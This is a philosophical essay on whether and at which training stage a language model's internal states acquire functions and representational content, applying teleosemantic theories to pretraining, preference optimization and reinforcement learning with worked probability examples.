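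Natural selection gives traits functions because it explains why they are there, distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, and allows for malfunction. Synapse selection does the same, so anyone who accepts functions in evolution should accept them here too, even if the two processes are not closely alike. Garson treats trial and error in the same way. An animal tries several behaviours, one of them brings a reward, and the tendency to behave that way outlasts the others. Unlike Millikan, Garson does not have to treat each later press of a lever as a copy of an earlier one.

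An obvious objection is that retention is too common to be enough for a function. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that rocks have the function of resisting erosion. Garson replies that the rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes does not affect the others. Neander suggested a harder case, a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson answers with a measure he takes from Matthewson, called linkage. It is the number of pairs that affect each other's chances divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only 18 of the 45 pairs touch, so linkage is 0.4. When several motor neurons compete for a muscle fibre that will keep only one, linkage is close to 1, because each neuron's success means failure for all the rest.

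Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, agrees that things can gain functions just by lasting, but rejects the condition that they must belong to a population whose members affect each other. Selection can favour the more drought-resistant of two plants at the edge of a desert even if neither affects the other, and the simplest models in population genetics assume no interaction at all. The condition also has the strange result that small stones on a beach form a population if each wave mixes them and knocks them together, while a pile of larger stones does not.

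Bourrat prefers to accept that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion, but only to a very low degree. The degree depends on how much adaptation has accumulated through selection. Things that merely persist accumulate little because a chance improvement in one cannot spread to the others, so there is no improved population for later changes to build on.

### What might compete inside a network

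Gradient updates make a weight slightly larger or smaller but rarely remove it, and a single weight usually contributes to many outputs. A better candidate for what training retains is a route, meaning a set of weights that together carry some information from the prompt to the output. One route might raise the probability of "Canberra" by connecting Australia with its capital. Another might raise the probability of "Sydney" because that city often appears near the word "Australia". The probabilities have to sum to one, so these routes compete directly.

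Routes that support the same token compete as well. With the loss used in pretraining, the pressure to raise the correct token's score is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = 1 - p_c$$

where *z<sub>c</sub>* is the score that the network gives the token before converting scores to probabilities, and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the resulting probability. At a probability of 0.4 the pressure is 0.6, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. Once one route has made "Canberra" nearly certain, any other route to the same answer gets one sixtieth of the reinforcement it would have had before. This is the sort of interaction that Garson requires, and it links every route that bears on the token. The whole network need not be a population. Garson does not count the whole brain as one either, and reports a rough linkage of 0.08 for the neurons in one region of the hippocampus. The relevant population is the group competing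 for the same target.

The fit is still imperfect, because natural selection needs variants that already exist, whereas a gradient update calculates an improvement without trying alternatives. During pretraining, a network can become more likely to write "Canberra" without ever having written it. This is closer to being shown the answer than to trial and error, and Garson notes that an animal can learn by copying another without any selection. Reinforcement learning fits better, since the model writes several answers and the update favours those that scored well. On a strict reading of Garson's theory, reinforcement learning might therefore create functions while pretraining does not, unless competition between routes is enough to count as selection.

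A contrast that Garson draws elsewhere in the article suggests a more lenient reading. Under Hebb's rule, neurons that fire together strengthen their connection whatever happens next, and Garson denies that this alone creates functions. A gradient update, however, depends on results, because it changes a weight according to how that weight affected the output and how the output scored. We can therefore explain why a route is there by what it did, which is the kind of explanation functions are meant to give. This holds for every training stage.

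On Bourrat's view, the lack of a population does not prevent gradient training from counting as selection. Bourrat's reason for ranking rocks so low also does not apply to networks, because each update starts from the weights left by earlier updates, so improvements can accumulate without anything having to multiply. If functions come in degrees, several training stages could each contribute to the function of one state, but nobody has proposed a way to measure how much each stage contributes in a network.

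### Feedback without a population

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Nicholas Shea's theory of content to language models. In Shea's theory, a disposition's function depends on what stabilized the disposition, with no mention of competition. Natural selection can stabilize a disposition, and so can learning from feedback or the disposition's own contribution to keeping the organism alive. A child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, so making the parent smile becomes a function of the clapping, regardless of how the child's ancestors behaved. The functions that Shea uses to explain content must also involve robust outcomes, which a system reaches from different starting points and despite disturbances. A model would meet this condition if it named Canberra in response to many phrasings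 of a question, but not if it did so for only one exact wording.

Shea's theory suits gradient training in two ways. First, it lets near misses shape a disposition, as when someone reaches for a target, gets close and does better next time. Most gradient updates are like this, since they follow outputs that were partly wrong. Second, it counts pretraining as learning from feedback, because the loss scores each of the network's own predictions. Shea's *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* argues from artificial networks that a new representation can develop without an explanation that mentions content. This matters because a theory that derives content from training would be circular if it had to describe training in terms of content.

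People choose the loss, the data and the target outputs, so a network's functions might be those its designers intended. The French philosopher Edmond Goblot argued around 1900 that natural selection and intelligent design are two forms of one process, in which one possibility is realized over others because of its advantage. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, replies that they are not one process, because "selection for an advantage" means human choice in one case and natural selection in the other. Training involves both kinds of selection, since developers choose a loss because of what they expect it to achieve, but nobody chooses the individual weights, which change because of their actual effects on the loss. Shea accepts that functions can come from design, but sets these functions aside when explaining where content comes from, because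 they depend on the content of the designer's thoughts.

### New contents from learning

Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, use learning to explain how animals can represent things their ancestors never encountered. They imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One neuron responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers eating. Eating red things brings food, so the connection from the red neuron survives and the other disappears. The surviving connection now has the function of causing the rat to eat in these circumstances. On the usual version of teleosemantics, its activity represents something edible, because the eating succeeds only if something edible is present. On Neander's version, it represents something red.

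Garson and Papineau do not think that all learned contents come from selection within a lifetime. A dog that hears a bell before every meal comes to expect food at the sound only because the neurons for the bell and the food have fired together. The new connection gets what Millikan calls a derived function from an evolved mechanism whose job is to pick up regularities in the animal's surroundings. Millikan could explain the rat's new connection in the same way, and Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends her approach against Garson and Papineau.

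The choice rarely matters for animals, because evolution built the learning mechanism and both explanations usually give the same function. It matters a great deal for a language model, because the program that updates the model is a human tool, and any functions derived from it would depend on what people made it for. Suppose that developers intend preference optimization to make a model more accurate, but the raters reward a common mistake. The states that this stage shapes have a truth-directed function if functions derive from the purpose of the tool, but their function is to win approval if functions come from what the updates reinforced.

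Garson and Papineau use drug addiction as a case in animals where the two explanations give different answers. Normally, unexpected rewards release dopamine, which strengthens the synapses behind the successful behaviour. Some drugs release dopamine directly, so they reinforce drug-seeking without any biological benefit. They call this a "rogue" selection mechanism, an unintended by-product of the normal one, and find it natural to say that drug-seeking has the function of obtaining the drug. If they are right, the functions a network acquires in training also depend on what the updates reinforced. But the argument relies on an intuition about addiction, which a defender of derived functions could reject by calling drug-seeking a malfunction of the learning system.

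### Dretske's learning period

Even if training can give states functions, some theories need a point at which it stops doing so. Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* started from the information a state carries about its causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske also used function to separate the causes that fix content from accidental ones. This separation depended on a learning period. While a child learns what a cat is, a teacher gives clear examples and corrects mistakes until a certain state occurs only when there is a cat. The information the state carries by then is its content. If a small fox later triggers the state, the child has made an error, because foxes played no part in fixing the content.

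Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, objected that no principled line separates the learning period from what follows. Children keep adjusting how they use a word for years, and this doesn't stop being practice on any particular day. Yet the theory needs an exact line, because the difference between truth and error depends on it. A child who applies the word to the fox is wrong if learning ended the day before, but right if it ends the day after, because the fox is then among the causes that fixed the content.

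Fodor also argued that the theory ignores what would have happened if a fox had turned up during the lessons. A fox would have triggered the state too, so the state already carried only the information that there was a cat or a small fox. The child had not met a fox yet, and moving the end of the period does not solve this problem.

Dretske's 1986 revision of the theory required a creature to be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories. No fixed list of nearer causes, such as light or magnetism, could then be what the state was about. The requirement seems to rule out error in innate perception, and by 1988 Dretske no longer applied it to all content. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that the appeal to learning still fails to make misrepresentation possible. Language models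 raise a separate difficulty. Post-training can teach a model new ways to reach the answer "Canberra", but if the model has only ever processed text, all of them go through text. What people write about the capital is therefore still a nearer common cause than the capital itself.

Fodor's demand for a line marking the end of the learning period seems at first easier to meet for language models than for children. Once developers stop training a model, its weights stay the same in every conversation, so there is an exact last update. If there were only one training stage, the learning period would end with that update, and philosophers would not have to choose an endpoint.

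Training has several stages, and the end of each is an equally exact place to end the learning period. Take a state that pushes the model towards "Sydney". If the learning period ended with pretraining, the state's content depends on what it carried information about while the network was learning to predict text. If it ended with preference optimization, the raters' reactions also helped fix the content, and if it ended with reinforcement learning, so did the answer key. Choosing the very last update would avoid picking a stage, but it would let a brief final stage revise contents established by training on trillions of tokens. Developers can also resume training from released weights, so an update is only the last one for a particular copy.

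The second half of Fodor's objection is also more serious for pretraining. Dretske's teacher keeps foxes out of the lessons, so Fodor has to imagine one appearing there. But nobody removes every false sentence from the pretraining text, and if many of those sentences give Sydney as the capital of Australia, the mistake actually occurs during the learning period. Reinforcement learning with a correct answer key is closer to Dretske's lessons, but it comes after the network has acquired most of its states.

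### What could count as recent

Modern-history theories count only recent selection, so they also need a cutoff for how far back it can go. For a network, we could measure recency in updates, tokens, training stages or the amount by which the weights changed, and these measures give different results.

For Olmo 3, the choice of window determines which training stages are included. According to its published token counts, the model processed about 5.74 trillion tokens over one run of each stage. The last one percent is 57 billion tokens, which covers supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and, unless the preference stage (whose token count is unreported) was very large, the end of the extension to long documents. The last tenth of one percent is less than 6 billion tokens, all of them in reinforcement learning. Of these two windows, only the larger would let a theory take example answers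 and raters' preferences into account.

| Measure of recency | What it would include | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Last stage | Often reinforcement learning alone | Developers could split or merge stages without changing the training |
| Last share of tokens | Depends on the percentage | Tokens differ greatly in how much they change the weights |
| Last number of updates | Depends on the number | One update may use a few thousand tokens or several million |
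| Last share of weight change | Probably much of pretraining, since later updates are small | A large change may leave behaviour alone, and a small one may transform it |
| Time in which a useless component would degenerate | Different periods for different components | Nobody has measured it for most components |

The last measure adapts Griffiths's evolutionarily significant period, which depends on opportunities to lose a trait. It is the best justified of the five because it gives a reason for the window's length. If a component has lasted through a period in which it would have decayed had it not been useful, its usefulness helps explain why it is still there. The other four windows have no such connection to what functions are supposed to explain.

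### Kept or merely left alone

A component can survive a later training stage because the stage maintains it or because the stage leaves it mostly unchanged. Suppose a model has one component for recalling capital cities and another for Finnish verb endings, and then goes through reinforcement learning on geography questions in English. Updates that happened to weaken the first component would lower the model's reward, and later updates would repair the damage. This is the closest thing in training to maintenance selection. The Finnish component doesn't contribute to these answers, so weakening it wouldn't lower the reward, and training wouldn't repair it. If it survives, it is only because the updates changed it little.

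A training stage makes almost no net change to a component that already works as well as possible, or to one that it never uses, so we cannot tell these cases apart by measuring how much the weights changed. A better test would be to damage each component slightly during the stage and continue training. If training restores the component, the stage was maintaining it. Even then, the test would show only that some effect of the component earned reward, and that effect might be pleasing raters or matching an answer key.

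Natural selection requires variation, which also has counterparts in training. Each update uses a small sample of the data, and differences between samples push the weights slightly off course. When later updates correct these errors, the correction is actual maintenance and should satisfy Godfrey-Smith's requirement, if his theory applies to single networks. A component that is never pushed off course needs no correction, but Griffiths's counterfactual clause could still give it a function, since training would have repaired any damage.

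Reinforcement learning can produce something like Schwartz's canalised traits, which have stopped varying. If all 16 answers that OLMo 2 writes to a prompt say "Canberra", they get the same score, so the reward does not push the model to change. The disposition to answer "Canberra" still earns full reward, so it is useful in Schwartz's sense, but it is no longer under selection on that prompt. This stage therefore reinforces a rewarded answer less often as the model gives it more reliably.

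Weight decay is a counterpart in networks to the shrinking of useless organs. It pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update:

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,u_t$$

Here *η* is the learning rate, *λ* the strength of the decay, and *u<sub>t</sub>* the change computed from the gradient. If a weight does nothing useful, *u<sub>t</sub>* stays near zero and the weight halves after about 0.69/(*ηλ*) updates. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and *λ* at 0.1, plausible values for pretraining, halving takes about 23,000 updates. With a learning rate of 0.000001, as in some reinforcement learning, it takes nearly seven million, far more updates than such a stage contains. Some post-training recipes turn off weight decay.

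If a weight is still large late in a long pretraining run, something has therefore usually counteracted the decay, which is some evidence of maintenance. Its survival through post-training is much weaker evidence, because idle weights would have survived too. Weight decay is also an imperfect guide to whether a component still works. Many networks rescale their activations between layers, so a component's weights can all shrink together without changing what it does. Updates made for other purposes can also damage an idle component long before decay would.

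### The Canberra example in numbers

The penalty for departing from the earlier model lets us calculate how much of an earlier stage should survive in the outputs. At the theoretical optimum, each answer's new probability is its earlier probability times exp(reward/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model enters this stage answering "Sydney" with probability 0.6 and "Canberra" with probability 0.4, and *β* is 0.5. Before rescaling, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by exp(2), or about 7.39, and a reward of 0 multiplies it by 1.

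If the reward goes to the true answer, the result is

$$P(\text{Canberra}) = \frac{0.4 \times 7.39}{0.4 \times 7.39 + 0.6} \approx 0.83$$

If it goes to the raters' mistake instead, the result is

$$P(\text{Sydney}) = \frac{0.6 \times 7.39}{0.6 \times 7.39 + 0.4} \approx 0.92$$

The rewards are equally large, but the mistake ends up more probable than the truth because it started with a higher probability. With a stronger initial bias, the earlier stage can outweigh the reward. If "Sydney" began at 0.99, a reward of 1 for the truth would raise "Canberra" only from 0.01 to about 0.07. A smaller *β* reduces the earlier stage's influence. With *β* at 0.1, the same reward would raise "Canberra" from 0.4 to more than 0.999.

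Some recent training recipes drop this penalty. Direct preference optimization still compares the model with a frozen copy, and OLMo 2's reinforcement learning used a light penalty. Olmo 3's developers removed it from their reinforcement learning stage. The ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers behind DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training models to reason at length, also removed it, arguing that such a model has to move far from where it started. Without the penalty, the optimum gives all the probability to the answer with the highest reward, whatever probability the earlier model gave it.

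Earlier stages can still limit the outcome in practice, because a verifier can only reward an answer that the model produces. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.4, the chance that it is missing from 16 answers is about 3 in 10,000. If it has a probability of 0.001, that chance is 98 percent, so most rounds of training on the question contain no correct answer to reinforce.

The formula compares only output probabilities, not the internal states behind them. Two networks could both reach 0.83 for "Canberra" by different means. Training might change the state that stores Australia's capital in one network so that it now favours "Canberra", while in the other that state still favours "Sydney" and training changes a later layer to override it. The penalty cannot favour either arrangement, because the output probabilities are the same. But the old state survives only in the second network, and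 anyone proposing a theory of content has to say whether its function survives too.

If a model's old outputs return, its old states may not have. Suppose that one stage rewards the raters' mistake and the next rewards the truth. Both stages use the same *β*, and each uses the model it received as its frozen copy. At the optimum, the first stage multiplies "Sydney" by 7.39 and the second multiplies "Canberra" by 7.39, so the probabilities end at 0.6 and 0.4 again. The model would answer this question exactly as it did before either stage, even though the training might have rebuilt the processing behind its answers.

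## Arguments about which training stage gives a language model's states their content

Gradient training may give a network's internal states functions without making it obvious what those functions are. Most philosophers who have written about this began with a different question, which is how a network that has only received text could represent anything else. They look for the answer in different parts of training, so they disagree about which stages matter.

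### Proximate and ultimate functions

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin drew on teleosemantics to doubt that a language model's outputs could be meaningful. He argued that pretraining teaches a network to predict missing words, a task that concerns only how words relate to one another. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, endorses this argument about pretraining, although Butlin has since modified his position.

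In a paper circulated in April 2023 and published in revised form in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière try to avoid the problem by distinguishing two kinds of function. On their account, the proximate function of a language model is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on text. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a real situation accurately. Similarly, a telegraph operator has to press a key in the right pattern, but may be doing so to report where a ship is, and that report can be false even if the pattern is correct.

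The distinction matters only if a model's states carry information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they do, because people wrote the training text and the world shaped what they wrote. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they have only heard or read about. Williams is less sure, since people often use words for things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. That is a problem for a state that is supposed to indicate something in the writer's surroundings, but it matters less for a state about Australia's capital, which only needs to correlate with a lasting fact that many texts report.

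It is harder to show that a model's state has a function than that it carries information. People can describe the same output as predicting a token, answering a geography question or pleasing a customer, but describing it in these ways doesn't give the processing behind it a function. On a selected-effects theory, processing has a function only if training reinforced it because it achieved the ultimate goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference optimization reinforces processing for this reason and, more tentatively, that pretraining sometimes does too. They also think that a prompt can give a model such a goal for the length of a conversation.

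### Training a model to be accurate

Developers usually tell raters to prefer answers that are truthful as well as helpful and harmless. If raters follow this instruction, a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital scores better than one that names Sydney, and training strengthens whatever processing produced the correct answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière, restating their argument for the Brains Blog, say that states which help a model produce true answers persist through this training because they carry information that matters to success. Those states would then have the function of carrying that information. A model that still answered "Sydney" would be failing to perform a function its training gave it, and so would be misrepresenting the world.

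The argument requires a model's success to depend on the facts, but the model need not be right most of the time. Prey animals often react to harmless shapes as if they were predators, because missing an attack is more dangerous than a false alarm, and their states can still represent predators. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which the dependence on facts is unusually clear. In 2020 Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a three-dimensional virtual environment. The agent looked at unfamiliar objects, received a name for each, such as "dax", and was then instructed to pick one up. Its reward depended on whether it picked up the right object, not on anyone's opinion about which object that was.

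In preference optimization, the facts affect the reward only through what raters believe. If raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training reinforces "Sydney" just as it would reinforce a true answer.

Such a reward favours the raters' beliefs over the truth whenever the two differ. Suppose that raters give 1 to the answer they believe and 0 to any other, and that their beliefs are correct for a proportion *q* of the questions. Processing that always produced the true answer would earn *q* on average, while processing that always produced the answer the raters believe would earn 1. If the raters are right 95 percent of the time, the difference is 0.05 per question. This may be too small for the network to develop separate processing for the raters' mistakes, especially if the mistakes follow no pattern.

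Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the fact that Canberra is the capital helps explain the reward by explaining why most raters believe it. They reason the same way about uranium, and the argument is reasonable when raters know the subject or look up the answer. It is much weaker when raters guess or choose an answer because it sounds confident, since something other than the fact then explains why training reinforced the answer.

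Williams's discussion of the frog that snaps at small, dark things suggests a stricter test. The frog's disposition survived because these things were nutritious, so a description of what the frog is doing should mention that they are nutritious, not that they are small and dark. A fly feeds the frog regardless of what anyone believes about flies, but raters give full reward to a false answer they believe and none to a true answer they disbelieve. If we apply the test strictly, the raters' belief explains the reinforcement, even on questions where that belief is true.

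### A change of task or an added aim

Williams starts from structural correspondences, in which relations among a network's internal states mirror relations among other things. Such correspondences are too common to determine content by themselves. Williams therefore requires that the network's processing respond to the internal relations, and that the correspondence explain the network's success at some task.

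Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), whose experiment Williams describes, found internal relations that seem to meet the requirement about processing. When a language model answered questions about capitals, certain layers added a vector to the activations, which turned a state favouring "Poland" into one favouring "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to a state favouring "China", the model favoured "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, so the vector cannot be the whole mechanism. Even where it works, the vector could correspond to the relation between a country and its capital or to the relation between a country's name and the word that usually answers such questions. These two relations mostly match, so examining the processing will not reveal which one the network represents.

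Williams uses the training history to decide. Pretraining stabilizes a disposition to produce probable continuations, and it does not select against the most likely continuation for being false. Reinforcement learning from human feedback selects answers by criteria about their meaning. So the two stages give the whole network different tasks, and the vector could help it succeed at either.

Williams uses an example to show that a model's success depends on how we describe its task. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków after a model has finished training, and that for a while hardly anyone hears about it. People go on writing "Warsaw", and so does the model. The model now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to continue text in the most probable way. Raters who had not heard the news would also approve of "Warsaw", so the example distinguishes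 truth from probability but not probability from approval. To find out whether preference optimization gives a model the task of being truthful or of being agreeable, we would need questions that raters get wrong.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that language models have representations and asks whether any of them are beliefs. It defines belief partly by its standard of correctness. Someone who believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake if this is false, but someone who only imagines it has not. On this view, a base model's states exist to help it assign the right probabilities to text, so they are defective only if they do this badly. Because raters can reward truthfulness, preference optimization can give the model's states the aim of being truthful, and they can then become beliefs.

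On this account, post-training adds the aim of truth to the states' existing aim of predicting text, so the states now also help to earn the reward. Hofweber and colleagues note that raters may also reward concision or elegance, so their argument lacks a rule for a state that serves one aim at the expense of another, such as one that makes answers more elegant but less accurate. They rightly limit their conclusion to models whose raters did reward truthfulness. They also allow that a model could acquire the aim of truth before post-training, for example if developers choose the pretraining text carefully. The people who select the text would then have the same role as raters, and their mistakes would have the same effect.

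Hofweber and colleagues assume that a state has content and then ask about its correctness. This is hard to do under teleosemantics, which uses a state's function to settle both. If a base model's state has only the function of helping to predict text, a teleosemanticist needs an argument that pretraining can give a state content about cities before claiming that the state represents Sydney as Australia's capital and that its falsehood is no defect.

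### Whether pretraining is enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from pretraining draws on the connection between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text can be used to compress it, by giving short codes to the tokens to which it assigns high probability. With an ideal code, the length of the compressed text is proportional to the pretraining loss, so lowering that loss means compressing the text better. No network has room to store trillions of tokens word for word, so it can reach a lower loss if it captures the regularities that produced them. Some of those regularities are in the world that the text describes, and a state may survive training because it tracks them.

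Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is most plausible in areas with strict rules, and their main example is the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. The record of a game lists only the square on which each disc was placed. If Black opens on d3, this traps the white disc on d4, which turns black. White can now play on c3 because that move would trap the disc on d4 again. The record doesn't include d4's change of colour, but a network that keeps track of it can predict that c3 is a possible next move.

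Othello-GPT is a network trained only on game records, with no built-in knowledge of the board or the rules. Researchers have found that its internal states encode the position of the discs and causally affect the moves it predicts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tracking the board is the most efficient way to predict the next move, so training selected some states because they track it. The proximate function of predicting tokens would thus give rise to an ultimate function of predicting legal moves. A state that marked the disc on d4 as white after it had been flipped to black would misrepresent the board, even if the network predicted White's next move correctly.

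A critic could say that the board is only part of the notation, much as grammar is part of a language. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a game has a small world of its own, with pieces and positions that are not made of words. Even if they are right, Othello is an unusually favourable case. The rules and the list of moves determine where every disc is, so a network cannot predict legal moves better by being wrong about the board. But if most of the text gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a network predicts the text better by repeating the mistake, because no list of sentences determines what the capital is.

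Hofweber and colleagues make this point about world models in general. A network might predict its training text best with a simpler, inaccurate model of the world, and that model would then be working as it should. An accurate model would usually help more, but its accuracy would matter only as a means to prediction.

However, an effect can be a function even if it is a means to something else. Natural selection favours organs only because they contribute to survival and reproduction, yet the heart has the more specific function of pumping blood. Similarly, a state could help to lower the loss by tracking the board, and have tracking the board as its function. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also reject the idea that a model cannot represent the world because its training only taught it to predict the next word. The objection from false world models does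 show that we have to look at each state separately, because one state may have lowered the loss by tracking the facts and another by tracking a popular error.

Grindrod defends the opposite view with a thought experiment about a highly sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A network trained on text in this language would plausibly predict it well and produce convincing new text, so success at prediction does not require any connection to the world. The argument does not show, however, that pretraining never provides such a connection. Text in the imaginary language has no facts to reflect, so no state could have lowered the loss by tracking them, whereas English text has many. Similarly, an eye that had evolved in a world without edges would have no edge detectors, but we could not infer anything from that about the edge detectors in our own eyes.

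It is easier to see what prediction alone gives a network if it has no other training. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, the announcement of a talk on work by Mallory, proposes to begin applying teleosemantics to language models with Word2Vec, a method from 2013. Word2Vec trains a small network to predict missing words and then keeps some of its weights as a vector for each word. Grindrod reports that, as Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014, one version of the method implicitly captures a statistic called pointwise mutual information:

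$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log \frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Here *P(w,c)* is how often a word *w* and a neighbouring word *c* occur together, and the denominator is how often they would by chance. If "Canberra" appears near "capital" twenty times as often as chance would predict, the value is about 3.0, using natural logarithms. If a common mistake makes "Sydney" appear near "capital" thirty times as often as chance would predict, the value for that pair is about 3.4.

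If the function of these vectors is to capture such statistics, the higher value for "Sydney" is correct. But the vectors also contain information about meaning that nobody put there. For example, the vector for "king" differs from the vector for "queen" in roughly the way that "man" differs from "woman". A defender of the pretraining argument could say that the vectors predict words well partly because they capture this difference, while a critic could say that the difference is only a pattern in how people use the words. Because these vectors have no later training stage, the two sides disagree only about how to describe one success condition. Post-training a larger network does not resolve that disagreement for the states that pretraining built.

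The question remains open for networks that receive pictures as well as words. In their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière concluded that the states of CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, are probably not about the world, because a matching task gives the network no suitable function. This conclusion is in tension with their treatment of Othello-GPT. If the most efficient way to predict moves is to track the board, the most efficient way to match a photograph with the caption "a dog on a beach" may be to track dogs and beaches.

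The arguments from pretraining and from preference optimization share a weakness, because in both stages the facts influence the weights through people, who are writers in pretraining and raters in preference optimization. If raters connect a model to the facts because their beliefs usually reflect the facts, then writers can do so too. But developers can ask raters to judge accuracy, whereas writers also produce jokes, novels and lies. Preference optimization therefore has a better claim than pretraining to a truth-directed function when raters are careful and well informed. When raters are careless or poorly informed, an encyclopedia may be a better guide to the facts than they are.

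### Identical weights with different histories

Coelho Mollo and Millière use two thought experiments to separate a network's weights from the history that produced them. In one, Swamp LLM, a model goes through the usual pretraining and post-training, while a second network is never trained but has random starting weights that happen to be identical to the trained model's. The two networks would give the same answers to every question. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless hold that the second network's states represent nothing, because no selection has given them functions. Its answers would be correct or incorrect only according to the people reading them.

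They add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the swamp network functions. So a stage does not have to be long, or build a state from nothing, to give it content. But the swamp network already performs as well as a fully trained model, so repeating the last part of that model's training might change it very little. If functions come only from updates that improve a state, the network would gain few of them. It would gain more if maintenance selection is enough, because training would then give a function to any state it kept in working order. States unrelated to the fine-tuning task would still have no function, although their counterparts in the trained model have one from pretraining.

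The Lucky Pre-Training thought experiment bears more directly on training stages. One network goes through pretraining and post-training. A second goes through only pretraining but by coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights. If pretraining can never give a state content about the world, the second network has none, despite its identical weights. If it sometimes can, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, the second network still has only the content that pretraining provides. It might represent positions in a board game but not the facts that raters corrected the first network about.

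This means that two networks could have identical activations when they answer "Canberra", although the state behind the answer represents the capital in one and a likely word in the other. Examining the weights or activations could not reveal the difference. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject historical theories of content. It also causes some difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who write in their blog post that a good theory of content for neural networks should help predict what happens when we intervene on internal states. Any intervention would have the same effect in both networks, so the difference in content cannot help predict that effect. The difference could still help explain how each network came to have the state, and what counts as an error when the state is active.

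Lucky Pre-Training shows what a theory implies when one history lacks a stage that another includes, but it doesn't cover cases where both stages acted on the same state and rewarded different things. A philosopher could therefore agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about both thought experiments and still think that pretraining fixes the content of the first network's states, that post-training replaces that content, or that the states have two functions.

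### Whether post-training is too small to matter

Grindrod objects to giving post-training such an important role. People ask whether language models represent anything because the models perform so impressively, and Grindrod attributes this performance to pretraining. GPT-3 improved on the best earlier results for a range of language tasks, including results from models fine-tuned for those tasks. Grindrod argues that it would therefore be odd if post-training, a "relatively marginal procedure", determined whether a model's states have content. Grindrod also thinks that pretraining cannot provide the right functions, and so concludes that theories of mental content do not support attributing such content to language models.

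Coelho Mollo and Millière's remarks on the swamp network suggest a reply. Functions depend on what the updates selected for, and a short stage can select for something that a long one did not. A network could become very good at predicting text without gaining the function of tracking the truth, and a little further training might then provide it. Performance may prompt people to ask about content, but it doesn't follow that content consists in performance. Post-training has also become less marginal since Grindrod wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models' abilities increasingly depend on it, and it took about nine percent of the computing time in the final runs for Olmo 3.

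The reply works against the claim that a small stage cannot create functions at all, but not against a narrower objection about the states that pretraining built. If post-training merely teaches a model to answer politely and in an orderly way, it may use the old state for Australia's capital without selecting it for accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires that post-training kept that particular state because it helped the model give true answers. The developers' instructions to raters included accuracy, but that does not establish that post-training kept the state for this reason.

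Grindrod's own proposal avoids the problem by considering words instead of internal states. Gareth Evans distinguished a name's producers, who can add to the information associated with it because they deal with the thing it names, from its consumers, who only use the name. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and can still use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name, since they have absorbed the information associated with names but never deal directly with what the names stand for.

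Grindrod reaches a similar result from Millikan's account of language. On that account, a word persists in a community because speakers and hearers both benefit when it has a certain effect, and this history gives each new use of the word its meaning. Pretraining makes a model sensitive to the reasons why people have used a word where they did, so those reasons help explain why the model uses it too. They would not explain the output of a program that simply chose the word most likely to follow the previous one.

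If Grindrod is right, a model that writes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" has written something false in English, whichever training stage led it to do so. This account of the sentence is plausible and does not depend on raters. But a pattern of activations is not a word that a community has passed on, so the account does not explain what the pattern is about. A model could produce a meaningful but false sentence using a state whose only function was to track likely text.

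### Human beliefs in place of the world

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives human raters a larger role than Coelho Mollo and Millière do. It argues that the activation vectors and features of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then shifts what they represent towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgments of outputs. It holds that neither stage makes the states represent the world, but that a system can have some kinds of competence, including understanding, without representing it.

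This position fits the calculation about raters, in which the reward followed belief whenever belief and truth differed. It also makes a clearer claim about successive stages than the idea of adding an aim does. If fine-tuning redirects a representation, a later stage can change what an earlier one established. A state that first tracked the words near "capital" would come to track what people think the capital is. If raters taught the model to say "Sydney", the state would be correct, because it would accurately represent their belief.

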